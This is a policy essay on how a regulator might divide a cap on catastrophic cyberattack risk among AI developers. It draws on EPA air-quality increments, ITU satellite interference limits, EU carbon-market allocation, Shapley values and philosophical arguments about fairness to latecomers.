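Many plants emit less than their permits allow, so the regulator has to decide whether to count actual or permitted emissions when the next applicant arrives. EPA explained its choice in 1980 with an imaginary plant that could physically emit 700 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. The model predicts that 700 tons would exceed the increment, so the company agrees to run the plant about 20 hours a day and gets a permit for 600 tons. Demand for its product turns out to be weak, and the plant emits 250 tons in its first year and 300 in each of the next two.

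When a second company applies, EPA's method counts the first plant at 300 tons, its average over the previous two years, although its permit allows 600. Stensvaag supposes that 600 tons would use 16 micrograms of the increment and 300 tons would use 8. Since the annual Class II increment for sulfur dioxide is 20, the second company appears to have 12 micrograms available instead of 4. If it uses all 12 and the first plant returns to full production, the two together use 28 micrograms, which is 40% over the increment even though both have obeyed their permits.

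Stensvaag found nothing in EPA's writings to suggest that it would lower the first plant's permit to 300 tons. He thought the method was plainly meant to make as much room as possible for industry. EPA did encourage states to lower a plant's limits in one similar situation, when the state had relaxed them and the plant hadn't used the extra allowance after three years.

The current rules still generally use a 24-month average. A regulator may choose a more representative period, or assume that a plant emits everything its permit allows. According to the eCFR, a plant that hasn't started normal operation is counted at its full potential emissions. This rule at least prevents a regulator from promising the same room to two companies before either has built anything.

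An AI regulator who copied this method could allow far too much total risk. Suppose each of the four incumbents uses only half of its permitted contribution. The measured total is 0.475%, so the regulator admits E and four more developers like it, which brings the total to 0.975%. If the incumbents then grow to their permitted levels, the total rises to 1.45%.

A two-year average would make this worse, because AI services can grow quickly. If a developer's contribution rises steadily from zero to 0.40% over two years, its average is 0.20%, half its current level. A factory needs time to expand and can't exceed its physical capacity, but an AI company with enough computers could add many millions of users before its two-year average caught up.

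Counting the full permits avoids the breach but wastes room. If A has a permit for 0.40% and uses only 0.30%, the actual total is 0.85%. The regulator still refuses E because the permits total 0.95%, even though E would fit under the cap as long as A stays at 0.30%. A better rule would count a developer's actual contribution only if the regulator also lowers that developer's permit to the same figure. A would then have to apply for more room before it grew, and would lose some of the security that made the permit valuable.

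### Making room by changing the estimate

EPA also allows a newcomer to recalculate how much room earlier plants have used. The analysis for one company, Westvaco, began with a simple model designed to overstate the effect on the air. EPA explained that if the simple model left no room, a later applicant could use a more sophisticated one and model all the sources again, as carefully as necessary to show that they met the limit.

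This is reasonable when the first estimate was deliberately high. But applicants will pay for a new estimate only if they expect it to create room, so nobody has the same incentive to find estimates that are too low. In the example, E could get its permit by persuading the regulator that A contributes 0.35% instead of 0.40%. If the true figure is 0.45%, neither A nor E has a reason to commission a study that would show it.

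Measuring the air could provide a check. The D.C. Circuit held in the same case that EPA couldn't dispense with monitoring altogether, even though it thought the available techniques unreliable. But Stensvaag found that regulators rarely wrote down a measured baseline, and that no clean area had a stated ceiling apart from the national limits. EPA added up the modelled increases and compared the sum with the increment. Stensvaag proposed setting real baselines and ceilings, then measuring whether the air met them.

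That remedy would be much harder to apply to AI. An air monitor can measure the combined concentration of a pollutant every day, whichever plants contributed to it. A regulator who caps the chance of a major cyberattack at 1% a year might see no attack for decades, whether the true total was 0.5% or 1.5%. The regulator would therefore depend on modeling even more than EPA does.

### Few refusals on record

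Clear cases of a newcomer being turned away because others had used up the increment are hard to find. In a 1994 article that Stensvaag quotes, Alan Loeb and Tiffany Elliott called the increment test "merely a routine analytical exercise" for applicants. Stensvaag read EPA's published notices and got the same impression of the vast majority of cases.

Oren reported in 1988 that the limit had most often constrained plants that would each have used up the whole 24-hour increment for sulfur dioxide alone. This usually happened in a valley, where the wind blew the smoke straight into a hillside. Moving the plant to level ground nearby might solve the problem. These companies had to change their plans because of their own emissions, not because they applied last.

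EPA came closer to a refusal in 1980, when it proposed to approve part of a change to a state's pollution plan and reject the rest. Stensvaag cites the proposal to show that regulators may relax the limits for some plants while refusing larger ones that would break the increment. Such a decision is based on size, which matters under a strict order of application only if the applicant doesn't fit within the remaining increment.

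In other cases, regulators found a way around the limit. An Indiana power plant's permit allowed enough sulfur dioxide to raise the 24-hour concentration by 98 micrograms per cubic meter, above the limit of 91. EPA proposed to approve the state's plan anyway, because the plant had recently emitted slightly less than its permit allowed. Scaled to those emissions, the increase would be about 90.

Wyoming wanted to stop legally treating the air over large areas of planned coal mines as outdoor air, which would exempt it from the increments. State officials acknowledged that the mines might otherwise exceed the increments. They suggested that the coal companies seek Class III status immediately, but EPA knew of no effort to do so. In 1992 EPA approved Wyoming's change on condition that the state and the companies did more monitoring and modelling. Congress had already told EPA to check whether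 its models overstated the dust from such mines.

Several things could explain the lack of refusals. The increments may be large compared with the growth that most areas see, or the technology requirement may keep each plant's share small. Companies may also give up, redesign or move before they apply, which would leave no refusal on record. And regulators may have counted generously enough to avoid refusing permits. Stensvaag based his conclusions on statutes, court decisions and EPA's notices, and warned that a full account would require tens of thousands of documents from permit files across the country.

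The programme gives good evidence about how an order-of-application rule works, but much weaker evidence about what happens once no room is left. The Indiana and Wyoming cases suggest that a regulator under pressure may change the count before it refuses anyone. An AI regulator might do the same, especially since its estimates would be easier to dispute.

### Certainty for those who apply first

Granting room in order of application has two advantages. The regulator only has to check whether each applicant fits within the limit, without deciding whether A's service is more valuable than E's or predicting who might apply in five years. A company also knows where it stands before it spends the money. Oren argued that one of the main benefits of a permit is that a company learns in advance what controls it will need, and that regulators would weaken this benefit by changing permits whenever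 later measurements differed from the model's predictions.

Stensvaag accepted that a company which had used its model honestly should have some protection, but he thought the protection should belong only to that company. The next applicant hasn't relied on the old estimate, so the regulator should tell it how much room is really left.

The newcomer then bears the consequences of the incumbent's mistake. Suppose the regulator learns that A's contribution is 0.45%, not 0.40%. A keeps its permit, but the incumbents' total rises to 1.00%, which leaves no headroom for E. Someone now has to cut 0.10 points before E can enter, twice as much as before. Under EPA's 1974 rules, too, a correction to the model affected only future applicants.

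The rule also rewards companies for claiming room early and for claiming more than they need. If A had asked for 0.60%, although it needed only 0.40%, the regulator would have admitted A and B at a total of 0.90%. C, at 0.15%, would no longer have fitted. D would have taken the last 0.10%, leaving none for E. The three permitted developers would contribute 0.80%, and 0.20 percentage points of A's permit would go unused.

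Clean-air law partly addresses unused claims. Under the rules in the eCFR, an approval expires if the company doesn't start building within 18 months, stops for 18 months or doesn't finish within a reasonable time. EPA can extend the 18 months if the company justifies it. A company can also meet the deadline without breaking ground, by signing construction contracts that it can't cancel without a substantial loss. These rules make it expensive to hold a place for a plant that the company never means to build, but they don't cover a company that builds the plant and then uses only half its permit.

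Eighteen months would be a long time to hold unused room for an AI model, since the AI Futures Project estimates that the whole dangerous stretch of development lasts that long. A much shorter deadline, of perhaps three months, would free the room sooner but give developers a reason to release models before they finish testing them. An AI developer that releases a model to keep its place starts adding to the total risk that day, whereas a power company that rushes to start construction still has years to check its pollution controls before the plant emits anything.

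## Dividing the total by formula, reserve or auction

A regulator can divide a cap by formula, reserve part of it for newcomers, or auction it, instead of filling it in order of application. In the five-developer example, all three rules can make room for E, but they differ in which developers get less.

| Developer | Asks for (% a year) | Equal shares | Proportional cut | Same rate per user | Reserve of 0.10 | Auction |
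| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.381 | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.0625 | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.0625 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Users served (millions) | 800 | 533 | 762 | 719 | 763 | 783 |

The last row assumes that no developer grows or improves its safeguards, so a developer that has to cut its risk turns users away. The reserve column assumes that all the incumbents cut their risk by the same percentage to create the reserve. The auction column assumes that a user is worth the same to every developer. If the total is divided by order of application, E is refused and the incumbents serve 700 million users.

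### Equal shares

With equal shares, each developer may contribute 0.20%. C, D and E receive more than they asked for, while A must halve its contribution and B must cut its contribution by a third. The actual total would then be only 0.75%, and A and B would have turned away 267 million people although a quarter of the cap was unused.

A better version gives no developer more than it asks for and divides what is left among the others. C, D and E take 0.35% between them, which leaves 0.65% for A and B. Half of that is 0.325%, but B needs only 0.30%, so A gets 0.35%. Only A then has to cut its risk, by an eighth, and the five developers together serve 750 million people. This version protects small developers, including new ones, however careless they are. C, for example, keeps its whole 0.15% even though its risk per user is three times A's.

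The obvious way to game equal shares is to split into several companies. If A became two companies under the basic rule, there would be six shares of 0.167%. A would hold two of them, or 0.333%, and each of the other developers would lose 0.033 percentage points. Under the better version, each half of A would ask for 0.20% and get it, and B, now the largest developer, would have to cut its risk to 0.25%. Even if the regulator counted all companies under the same owner as one, A could license its model to a company it doesn't own.

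Equal shares also shrink whenever a new developer arrives. A regulator who wants to promise a fixed share has to guess in advance how many developers there will be. Governments made a similar guess when they limited radio interference from satellites.

### The assumption of 3.5 satellite networks

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a dish on the ground can point at it permanently. Other satellites, such as those in SpaceX's Starlink network, move across the sky and may interfere with the dish if they use the same frequencies. The dish picks up the combined interference from all the moving networks.

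The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Its member governments adopted provisional interference limits in 1997 and revised them in 2000. *Resolution 770 After WRC-23*, by the radio-engineering firm Transfinite, explains the method. Engineers calculated the share of sample radio links' downtime that was due to interference, and looked for a limit on total interference that kept this share within 3%. Governments then converted that limit into one for a single network.

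To make the conversion, they assumed the equivalent of at most 3.5 networks, according to the ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023). The number doesn't have to be whole, because networks with different orbits add different amounts of interference. When an operator files plans for a network, the ITU's radio bureau uses a computer model to check them against the single-network limit. A newcomer has to meet the same limit as the first operator, and the bureau doesn't need to know how much of the total is still unused.

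In the five-developer example, the same method would give each developer 1.00 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.286%. C, D and E would be well below that, but A and B would have to cut their risk to 0.286%, which would bring the total to 0.92%. So five developers can fit under a total limit meant for 3.5, as long as some don't use their full share. If all five used their full share, the total would be 1.43%, and if seven did, it would be 2.00%, without any developer breaching its permit.

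The ITU's total limit still applies when more networks appear. Governments must take all possible steps to keep the combined interference within it, if necessary by having operators modify their systems, and must quickly reduce any excess. They are supposed to meet regularly to calculate the total and ensure that the allowance is "shared fairly", but the resolution doesn't define a fair share. So the governments that set the single-network limit postponed dividing the total until operators had satellites in orbit to protect.

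These meetings can't do much beyond organizing themselves until there is an agreed method for calculating the total. In 2023 governments urgently asked for one, preferably before 30 July 2027. The ITU's 2015 version of the resolution had already asked for a procedure to keep operators within the total. In October 2025 the satellite operator SES was still submitting a *Proposed overview process for evaluating compliance with aggregate epfd limits* (2025).

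Both versions of the resolution predict that the number of networks will probably stay small, because networks have to avoid interfering with one another. AI developers don't face that constraint, since their models can all run at the same time without interfering.

The United States has since replaced these limits at home. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) instead limits how much each network may degrade a geostationary service when the operators haven't reached their own agreement. One of the new limits allows a network to make a link unavailable for up to an additional 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Five networks at that limit would cause about 44 hours of extra downtime a year if their effects simply added up. The FCC expects a lower total because the measures that networks take to avoid each other also reduce their combined interference.

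The FCC declined to set a new limit on total interference. Nobody had proposed a figure or submitted a study of combined interference, and governments still hadn't settled how to apply the old limit after more than 25 years. The FCC also argued that limiting new entry out of fear of interference that may never arise would unreasonably restrict competition. It had made a similar decision in *Spectrum Sharing Rules for NGSO Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2024), where it declined to cap the total interference from later networks into earlier ones.

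Waiting to see whether the total becomes a problem is reasonable if engineers can measure the interference and operators can reduce their power. It is much less attractive for AI, where the first clear sign of a problem may be a billion-dollar cyberattack.

Whether newcomers will benefit is also disputed. The FCC expects looser limits to help new networks, and cites estimates from SpaceX and Amazon, which both stand to gain, that the same number of satellites could provide 100% to 700% more capacity. According to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Still at Odds on Sharing Rules with SES, Viasat*, the analyst Armand Musey warned that raising power limits now could make it hard for other low-orbit broadband networks to enter the market.

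The old ITU limits remain. In 2023 governments rejected a proposal, co-signed by the United States, to put a review of the limits on the agenda for 2027. They asked instead for technical studies "without any regulatory consequences".

The single-network limit also gives operators a reason to split a network across several filings. The ITU resolution notes that some networks use several filings, sometimes submitted by different countries. A network with three filings, each at the limit, could use 3 ÷ 3.5, or 86%, of the total. Viasat, a competitor of SpaceX, analyzed 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites both under their separate filings and under a combined one. DISH Network (2023), another competitor, told the FCC that SpaceX's calculation showed the combined system complying only because it used the wrong exclusion zone around the geostationary satellites. A court later upheld the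 FCC's approval of the network. Courthouse News reported that the judge wrote that DISH had no "smoking gun" proving that Starlink would exceed the limits. But the court was reviewing the FCC's decision, so it didn't have to determine how much interference the satellites cause.

### Shares based on risk or on users

A proportional cut treats developers alike in that it reduces every request by the same percentage. The five developers together ask for 1.05% and the limit is 1.00%, so the regulator multiplies each request by 1.00 ÷ 1.05, or 0.952, a cut of just under 5%. A company gains nothing by splitting in two, because its halves would together receive the same share as the whole company.

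But a company can gain a lot by asking for too much. If A asked for 0.60% instead of 0.40%, the requests would total 1.25% and the regulator would multiply each by 0.8. A would get 0.48%, which is more than it needs, and E would get only 0.08%. The regulator could use measured contributions instead of requests, but then E, which has no record, would get nothing. Incumbents would also have a reason to postpone safety improvements until after the measurement, since a lower contribution would mean a smaller permit.

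Allowing every developer the same risk per user avoids rewarding poor safeguards. Dividing the 1.00% cap among 800 million users gives 0.125% per 100 million. A and E are below that rate and have room to grow. B has to cut its contribution by about 17%, D by about 38% and C by about 58%. If these three turned users away instead of improving their safeguards, about 81 million people would lose their service. A and E could take all of them, and the total risk would be 0.96%, still under the cap.

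This rule depends on how the regulator counts users. To keep its present 0.15%, C would have to report about 132 million users instead of 50 million. It could make up part of the difference with free accounts that people rarely open, or by adding its model to an app they already have. If C reported 132 million, the common rate would fall to 0.113% per 100 million, and B and D would have to cut further because of C's inflated count. Counting only active users would help, although a developer could also pay for automated activity. Even an accurate count is a poor measure of benefit, because it gives a research team designing medicines the same weight as the same number of people asking for recipes.

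The European Union uses a similar rule in its carbon market. It caps emissions from power stations, factories, ships and planes, and companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit. Many factories get some allowances free. The free amount depends on a factory's output and on a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of product at the most efficient 10% of installations (European Commission, 2025). A dirtier factory has to buy allowances for the rest of its emissions.

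The benchmark for the five developers might be 0.10% per 100 million users, the rate that A and E achieve. A would then get 0.40% free, B 0.20%, C and D 0.05% each, and E 0.10%. That comes to 0.80%, leaving 0.20% for sale. B, C and D would need another 0.25% between them to keep all their users, so they would have to compete for the 0.20% or improve their safeguards.

To keep the figures accurate, EU factories report their production every year, and officials adjust the free allowances when average output over two years changes by at least 15%. Factories made more than 3,900 applications a year under this rule from 2021 to 2024, so even a fairly mechanical rule takes a lot of administration. The 15% threshold also allows hoarding. Under the same rule, A could lose almost 60 million users and still keep its whole 0.40%. Nearly 0.06% would then go unused, while E needs only another 0.05% to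 enter under the original cap.

### A reserve for new entrants

A regulator can hold back part of the cap for developers that arrive later. With a reserve of 0.10%, the incumbents have to cut their contributions by about 5% to fit into the remaining 0.90%. The reserve covers everything E needs but leaves nothing for a sixth developer, so a reserve of this size only moves the last-entrant problem from E to the next applicant.

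The regulator also has to decide who counts as new. Suppose A, B and C apply first and take 0.85% from the general pool. D doesn't fit in the remaining 0.05%, but it also counts as new, so it takes the reserve. When E applies, only 0.05% is left, the same as if there had been no reserve.

The EU carbon market's new entrants' reserve held 480.2 million allowances for 2013 to 2020, about 3% of the total cap for that period. New installations and existing ones that increased their capacity could draw on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first status update for New Entrants' Reserve (NER)* (2014).

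Installations used little of the New Entrant Reserve. Carbon Pulse (2016), a news service, reported that about 80% was unclaimed at the start of 2016 and attributed the low demand to slow industrial growth. A year later, the European Commission (2017) had reserved 114.1 million allowances for 527 installations, which left 76.2%. *EU ETS New Entrant Reserve (NER)* reports that 335.9 million allowances, or 70%, were still available in January 2018, five years into the eight-year period.

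The second reserve began in 2021 with 331.3 million allowances. These included unallocated allowances from the previous period and 200 million from the Market Stability Reserve, which holds allowances the EU has kept off the market. The Commission also uses the new entrants' reserve to adjust free allowances when existing factories grow or shrink. By mid-2025, growth had again not used up the reserve. Changes in production had instead reduced free allocation by a net 173.7 million allowances, because the pandemic and the energy crisis had cut output in some industries.

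This history doesn't show that a small reserve would be enough for AI developers. The 527 installations received about 217,000 allowances each on average, so the first reserve could have supplied about 2,200 installations at that average, whereas E alone would use the whole reserve in the example. If the AI regulator set aside 3% of its cap, as the EU did, the reserve would be 0.03%, less than a third of what E needs.

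The EU reserve also has a different purpose, which is to make entry cheaper. A new factory that gets no free allowances can still buy them and open. In the example, E can't operate at all without room under the cap, so an AI regulator would be under much more pressure when its reserve ran out.

If a company closed, the regulator could add its share (0.10% for D) to the reserve for the next applicant, or cancel the share and lower the cap. The EU encourages governments that close power stations to cancel allowances, so that other companies don't use them to emit more. Germany had 514,000 allowances cancelled in 2025 because of plants it closed in 2023.

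An incumbent could take part of the reserve by posing as a newcomer, for instance by releasing its next model through a new subsidiary. If expansion counted as entry, as it did in the EU, an incumbent could use the reserve openly, so A could take 0.06% for its stronger model and leave 0.04% for E. A regulator could limit the reserve to developers with no ties to an incumbent, but many AI start-ups depend on larger companies for money or computers, so the regulator would have to decide how much dependence to allow.

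Until someone claims the reserve, 100 million people go without a service that A could have provided within the cap. But the unused room keeps the actual total at 0.90%, which gives some protection if the estimates are too low. That protection disappears when E arrives, so the regulator shouldn't count the reserve as part of its safety margin.

### Selling the room

The EU auctions up to 57% of its allowances. It held 221 auctions in 2024, at prices between €49.50 and €75.35 a tonne.

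Suppose the AI regulator sells its 1.00% in 100 one-year lots of 0.01% each. A and E can serve 10 million users with one lot, B 6.7 million, D 5 million and C 3.3 million. If each user brings in $10 of profit a year, A and E will pay up to $100 million for a lot, B $67 million, D $50 million and C $33 million. They want 105 lots between them, so C, the lowest bidder, gets only 10 of its 15. The developers serve 783 million people, more than under any other rule in the table that keeps to the cap, because those with the safest services can bid the most.

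That result depends on the assumed earnings of $10 per user. If C sells to businesses and earns $40 per user, it can bid $133 million and get all its lots, and D loses out instead. If E is a start-up that earns $2 per user in its first year, it can bid only $20 million. E then gets 5 of the 10 lots it wants, and the only developer that has to cut is one of the two safest.

A could also buy lots to keep E out. The four companies other than E want 95 lots, so A only has to buy the last five at slightly more than E's $20 million each. That costs about $100 million, or 2.5% of A's $4 billion in profit, and removes a competitor that hoped to serve 100 million people. The actual total stays at 0.95%, the same as when the regulator refuses E. To prevent this, the regulator could limit how much each company may buy and take back unused lots.

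Proving that a company is hoarding can be difficult. Octus reported SpaceX's claim that DISH "barely uses the spectrum" it holds for mobile services and only appeared to use it for satellites. SpaceX is a competitor, and its letter didn't cite the specific financial filings behind part of the claim. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a developer that ran a minimal service to keep its lots, unless the rules set a minimum level of use.

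Many traders in the EU carbon market don't need allowances for their own emissions. Investment firms and banks accounted for about 62% of trading in 2025, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. These firms also help companies buy allowances and manage price risk, so their share of trading isn't evidence of hoarding. But allowance prices fell 29% over three months in early 2026, and a small AI developer would find it hard to plan around swings like that.

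A market with five bidders would probably work less well than the EU's, which covers thousands of installations. Each bidder would know roughly what the others needed, and one large company could decide the outcome. Selling room would also give developers a direct reason to underreport their risk. At $33 million a lot, C would save about $167 million a year by persuading an assessor that its contribution was 0.10% instead of 0.15%.

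### Shapley values and Euler allocation

All these rules require a figure for each developer's contribution, which is hard to define when the risks interact. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case in which a group produces something worth 1 if everybody takes part and nothing if anyone is missing. Each member's participation makes a difference of 1, so the contributions add up to more than the total of 1 to be divided. The asbestos mines are the opposite case, because no single mine makes a difference once the other four exist, so the contributions add up to zero.

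The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, solved this by averaging over every possible order of arrival. For AI developers, the regulator would imagine them entering one at a time, record how much each one raises the total risk, and repeat the exercise for all 120 orders. If *R*(*S*) is the total risk when only the developers in group *S* operate, the share of developer *i* is

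φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*R*(*S* with *i*) − *R*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of developers, |*S*| is the number in the group, and the sum covers every group that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*. For the asbestos mines, the second one to arrive makes the difference, and each comes second in 24 of the 120 orders, so each gets a fifth of the responsibility.

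Shapley showed that only this formula meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who always make the same difference get the same share.
- A member who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If there are two separate totals to divide, dividing them separately gives the same result as dividing their sum.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, later showed that the conditions need to hold only for the problem at hand, the smaller versions of it with some members missing, and whatever can be built by adding and subtracting these.

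If the five developers' risks add up, the order makes no difference and the Shapley values are the contributions already in the ledger. Shapley values become useful when models are more dangerous together. In the earlier example where each pair of models adds 0.01%, the Shapley value splits each pair's added risk equally between the two, so E's share is 0.12%.

The result also depends on which total the regulator divides. Suppose it divides only the 0.05% by which the five developers exceed the cap. No four of them exceed the cap, so this is the case from the course slides in which everybody is essential, and each developer is responsible for 0.01%. If each cut its contribution by that amount, A would lose a fortieth of its contribution, while D and E would each lose a tenth. D and E could reduce their combined cut from 0.02% to 0.0125% by merging, because the merged company would bear one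 of four equal shares instead of two of five.

Shapley values require a lot of guesswork. For five developers, an assessor has to estimate the total risk for 32 possible groups, including the empty one, and for twenty there are more than a million. Almost none of these groups has ever existed on its own, so there is no record to check the estimates against.

Euler allocation, which financial firms use to divide the risk of a portfolio among its parts, needs much less. Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* proposes adapting it to AI and gives the formula as

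*RC*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*R*/∂*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the size of one part, and ∂*R*/∂*x*ᵢ is how fast the total risk rises as that part grows. The shares add up to the total if doubling every part exactly doubles the risk, a property called homogeneity of degree 1.

The chance of a catastrophe usually fails this test. In the earlier example of three developers racing to build a superintelligence, Euler allocation again leaves 80.64 of the 89.28 points unassigned. It assigns too much risk if models are more dangerous together. If doubling two developers quadruples the risk from combining their models, the formula assigns all of that risk to each of them. The shares in the example would then add up to 1.25%, although the total is 1.15%.

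One fix is to imagine all the developers growing together from nothing to their present size, and to average each one's effect along the way. The idea comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one matters. In the example with pairs of models, this method gives the same shares as the Shapley value.

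Euler allocation may work better for dividing a safety margin, because the typical error in the total does double when every contribution doubles. That error is about 0.108 points if, as assumed earlier, the estimates have independent errors of a fifth. Euler allocation attributes 0.059 points of it to A, 0.033 to B, 0.008 to C, and 0.004 each to D and E. A accounts for over half of the error, so a regulator who wanted a margin of that size would have good reason to ask A for most of it instead of leaving it all to E. A could reduce its share to 0.035 points by splitting in two and claiming that the errors in the two estimates were independent, but that claim would be doubtful if both halves ran the same model.

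### Why shares of blame make poor permits

Even with a perfect division of responsibility, the regulator wouldn't know whom to admit. In the earlier example of attackers who can use C or D equally well, whichever developer arrives first adds the whole 0.20% of risk, so each has a Shapley value of 0.10%. That divides the blame fairly, but closing only one developer would leave the total unchanged.

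Shares of blame also leave out benefits. Developer A has the largest share of the five, 0.40%, because it has the most users, but no developer in the example has a lower risk per user.

The biggest difficulty is that a large share burdens a developer when a court divides costs but benefits it when a regulator divides permits. If a court divides the cost of a cyberattack by Shapley value, C pays three times as much per user as A, which gives it a reason to improve. If a regulator issues permits in the same proportions, C is allowed three times as much risk per user as A. Using the shares to set a yearly fee or an insurance premium would keep the incentive to improve, and the regulator could then divide the permits by a rule that takes users or benefits into account.

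## Deciding whether refusing the newcomer is fair

A regulator that divides the cap in order of application eventually has to refuse E, and E has two complaints. D is no safer than E but keeps its permit because it applied earlier. C keeps its permit too, although it creates three times as much risk per user as E.

The regulator can reply that it applied the same rule to everyone, since each applicant had to fit under the cap and E didn't. But a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair, as admitting developers in alphabetical order would be. Order of arrival would be easier to defend if each developer had the same one-in-five chance of coming last. In practice, developers can apply sooner if they have more money and computers, or if they are willing to release a model early. If E was ready before D but spent another six months testing its safeguards, it lost its place by being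 careful.

The people who would suffer from a cyberattack care about the total risk, whoever causes it, and many of them may not use any of the five services. They have a good objection if the regulator admits E without reducing the risk from the others, because the total would be 1.05% after the regulator had promised them 1.00%. Refusing E spares them 0.10 percentage points a year, but refusing D would spare them the same amount and refusing C would spare them 0.15, so a refusal can be fair to the public and still unfair to E.

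Both kinds of fairness favor E over C, though. If E operated in C's place, the total risk would fall to 0.90% and the permitted developers would serve 750 million people instead of 700 million. C would be worse off, as would those of its users who couldn't easily switch to another developer. E's strongest complaint is therefore that the regulator lets C keep its permit, not that it enforces the cap.

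### Whether one more developer makes a difference

One argument for refusing E is that it would add to the danger, whatever the other developers do. E might answer that 0.10% a year is too little to matter. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this kind of answer a common mistake in "moral mathematics". He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore every chance of one in a million or less. If many reactors each have many parts, and each part has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, there will be a catastrophe fairly soon. He concludes that small chances matter when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance many times.

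Parfit would multiply the chance by the harm and compare the result with the benefits. For an attack that costs $1 billion, E's 0.10% is an expected loss of $1 million a year, or one cent per user. For an attack that kills a million people, it is 1,000 expected deaths a year. The benefits of E's service would easily outweigh the expected loss of money but almost certainly not the expected deaths. But this comparison adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. A hospital patient who never uses E's model may reasonably object to bearing more risk so that somebody else can have a better assistant, and a cap gives that patient some protection.

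This argument against E applies equally to D. Parfit also proposed a test for who belongs to a group that causes harm together. The group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the five-developer example, any four developers fit under the cap, so any one of the five could prevent the breach by withdrawing. That makes five smallest groups of one developer each, and E is in only one of them.

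Parfit noticed a similar problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, although four would be enough. That case has no single smallest group either, and he said the test needed a further claim. Likewise, the regulator needs a further reason to single out E.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a case where the last person really is different. A butcher orders another crate of chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but the 25th causes the farm to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering the order, so each purchase has an expected harm of one chicken. But if a yellow light came on after the 24th sale, the next customer would know that buying a chicken would trigger the order.

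With the ledger at 0.95%, E's entry would take the total over the 1.00% cap, but the regulator chose that number, and nothing special happens to the public when the total reaches it. E's entry raises the chance of an attack by about 0.10 points, just as D's did. E's risk doesn't come after the others' either, because attackers can use all five models on the same day. E would resemble the 25th customer only if there were a real threshold near the cap, for instance if emergency teams could cope with attacks at the present rate but not at a higher one. Even then, an incumbent that added enough users could also push the total over the threshold.

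Averages can also mislead. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues against how Kagan, Parfit and others use expected consequences. According to a blog post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of his points is that someone who knows how much slack a supply chain has may be confident that a single purchase is nowhere near triggering a new order, even if the average suggests a reasonable chance. Similarly, an assessor who knows how attackers choose between models might find that E's true effect is far from 0.10 points.

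If attackers could use any of the five models equally well, E might add nothing to the total risk. Under Parfit's test, E would still share responsibility for attacks, since preventing them would require all five developers to withdraw. But refusing E alone wouldn't prevent any attacks. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that a single act sometimes has no chance of making a difference in such cases.

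Some philosophers answer that simply taking part in a group that causes harm is wrong. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds this unsatisfactory. In an example she takes from Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. If the only reason to give water were to express solidarity, a donor could hold up a banner instead and keep the pint. A regulator that refused E only to affirm the importance of the cap would be making a similar gesture.

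Nefsky also argues that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference by itself. Refusing E might therefore be worthwhile as one step in a plan that also made the other four models harder to misuse. Without such a plan, attackers would keep using the incumbents' models, and E's 100 million users would lose a service with no benefit.

### What the incumbents can claim

The incumbents' better argument is that they relied on their permits. A built a service for 400 million people on the understanding that it could keep running it. If the regulator could withdraw a permit whenever a slightly safer company applied, few companies would make long-term investments, including in better safeguards.

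But an incumbent can rely only on the terms of its permit. A one-year permit gives no claim to a second year, and even a long permit may require the holder to keep its safeguards up to date. Reliance is also a better reason to give a company time to adjust than to let it stay the same forever. C could reasonably expect to stay in business, but it would be much less reasonable for it to expect to create three times as much risk per user as A for as long as it liked.

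The regulator can also argue that E knew the cap was nearly full before it built its model. That weakens any claim E makes for its wasted investment, as long as a public ledger showed that only 0.05% was left. But E had no such warning if the regulator discovers an error in A's estimate after E has spent its money. Warning E about a rule also doesn't make the rule fair, and E may have reasonably expected a regulator concerned with safety to find room for a developer safer than C. The same argument also applies to the incumbents if the regulator warned them that their permits might shrink.

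A third claim is that being first gives a company a right to what it uses. Philosophers have discussed this idea in climate policy, where it could give countries with high past emissions larger emission rights than others. Most have disliked it. Simon Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it. Bovens (2011) quotes that remark in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* and then defends the idea.

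Bovens begins with John Locke's account of how people come to own land. They may fence off part of an unowned common if they take no more than they can put to good use and leave "enough and as good" for others, which Bovens takes to mean that nobody ends up worse off. Once another fence would make somebody worse off, nobody may fence off more land. The existing owners keep their plots, even though some plots are bigger than others and latecomers have none.

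Bovens applies the same reasoning to a lake where people have sailed since the 1800s. Around 1960 the lake becomes crowded, so the existing owners get licenses for their boats and newcomers have to buy a license from one of them. He thinks this arrangement is reasonable, though he might adjust the rules to give persistent newcomers a chance.

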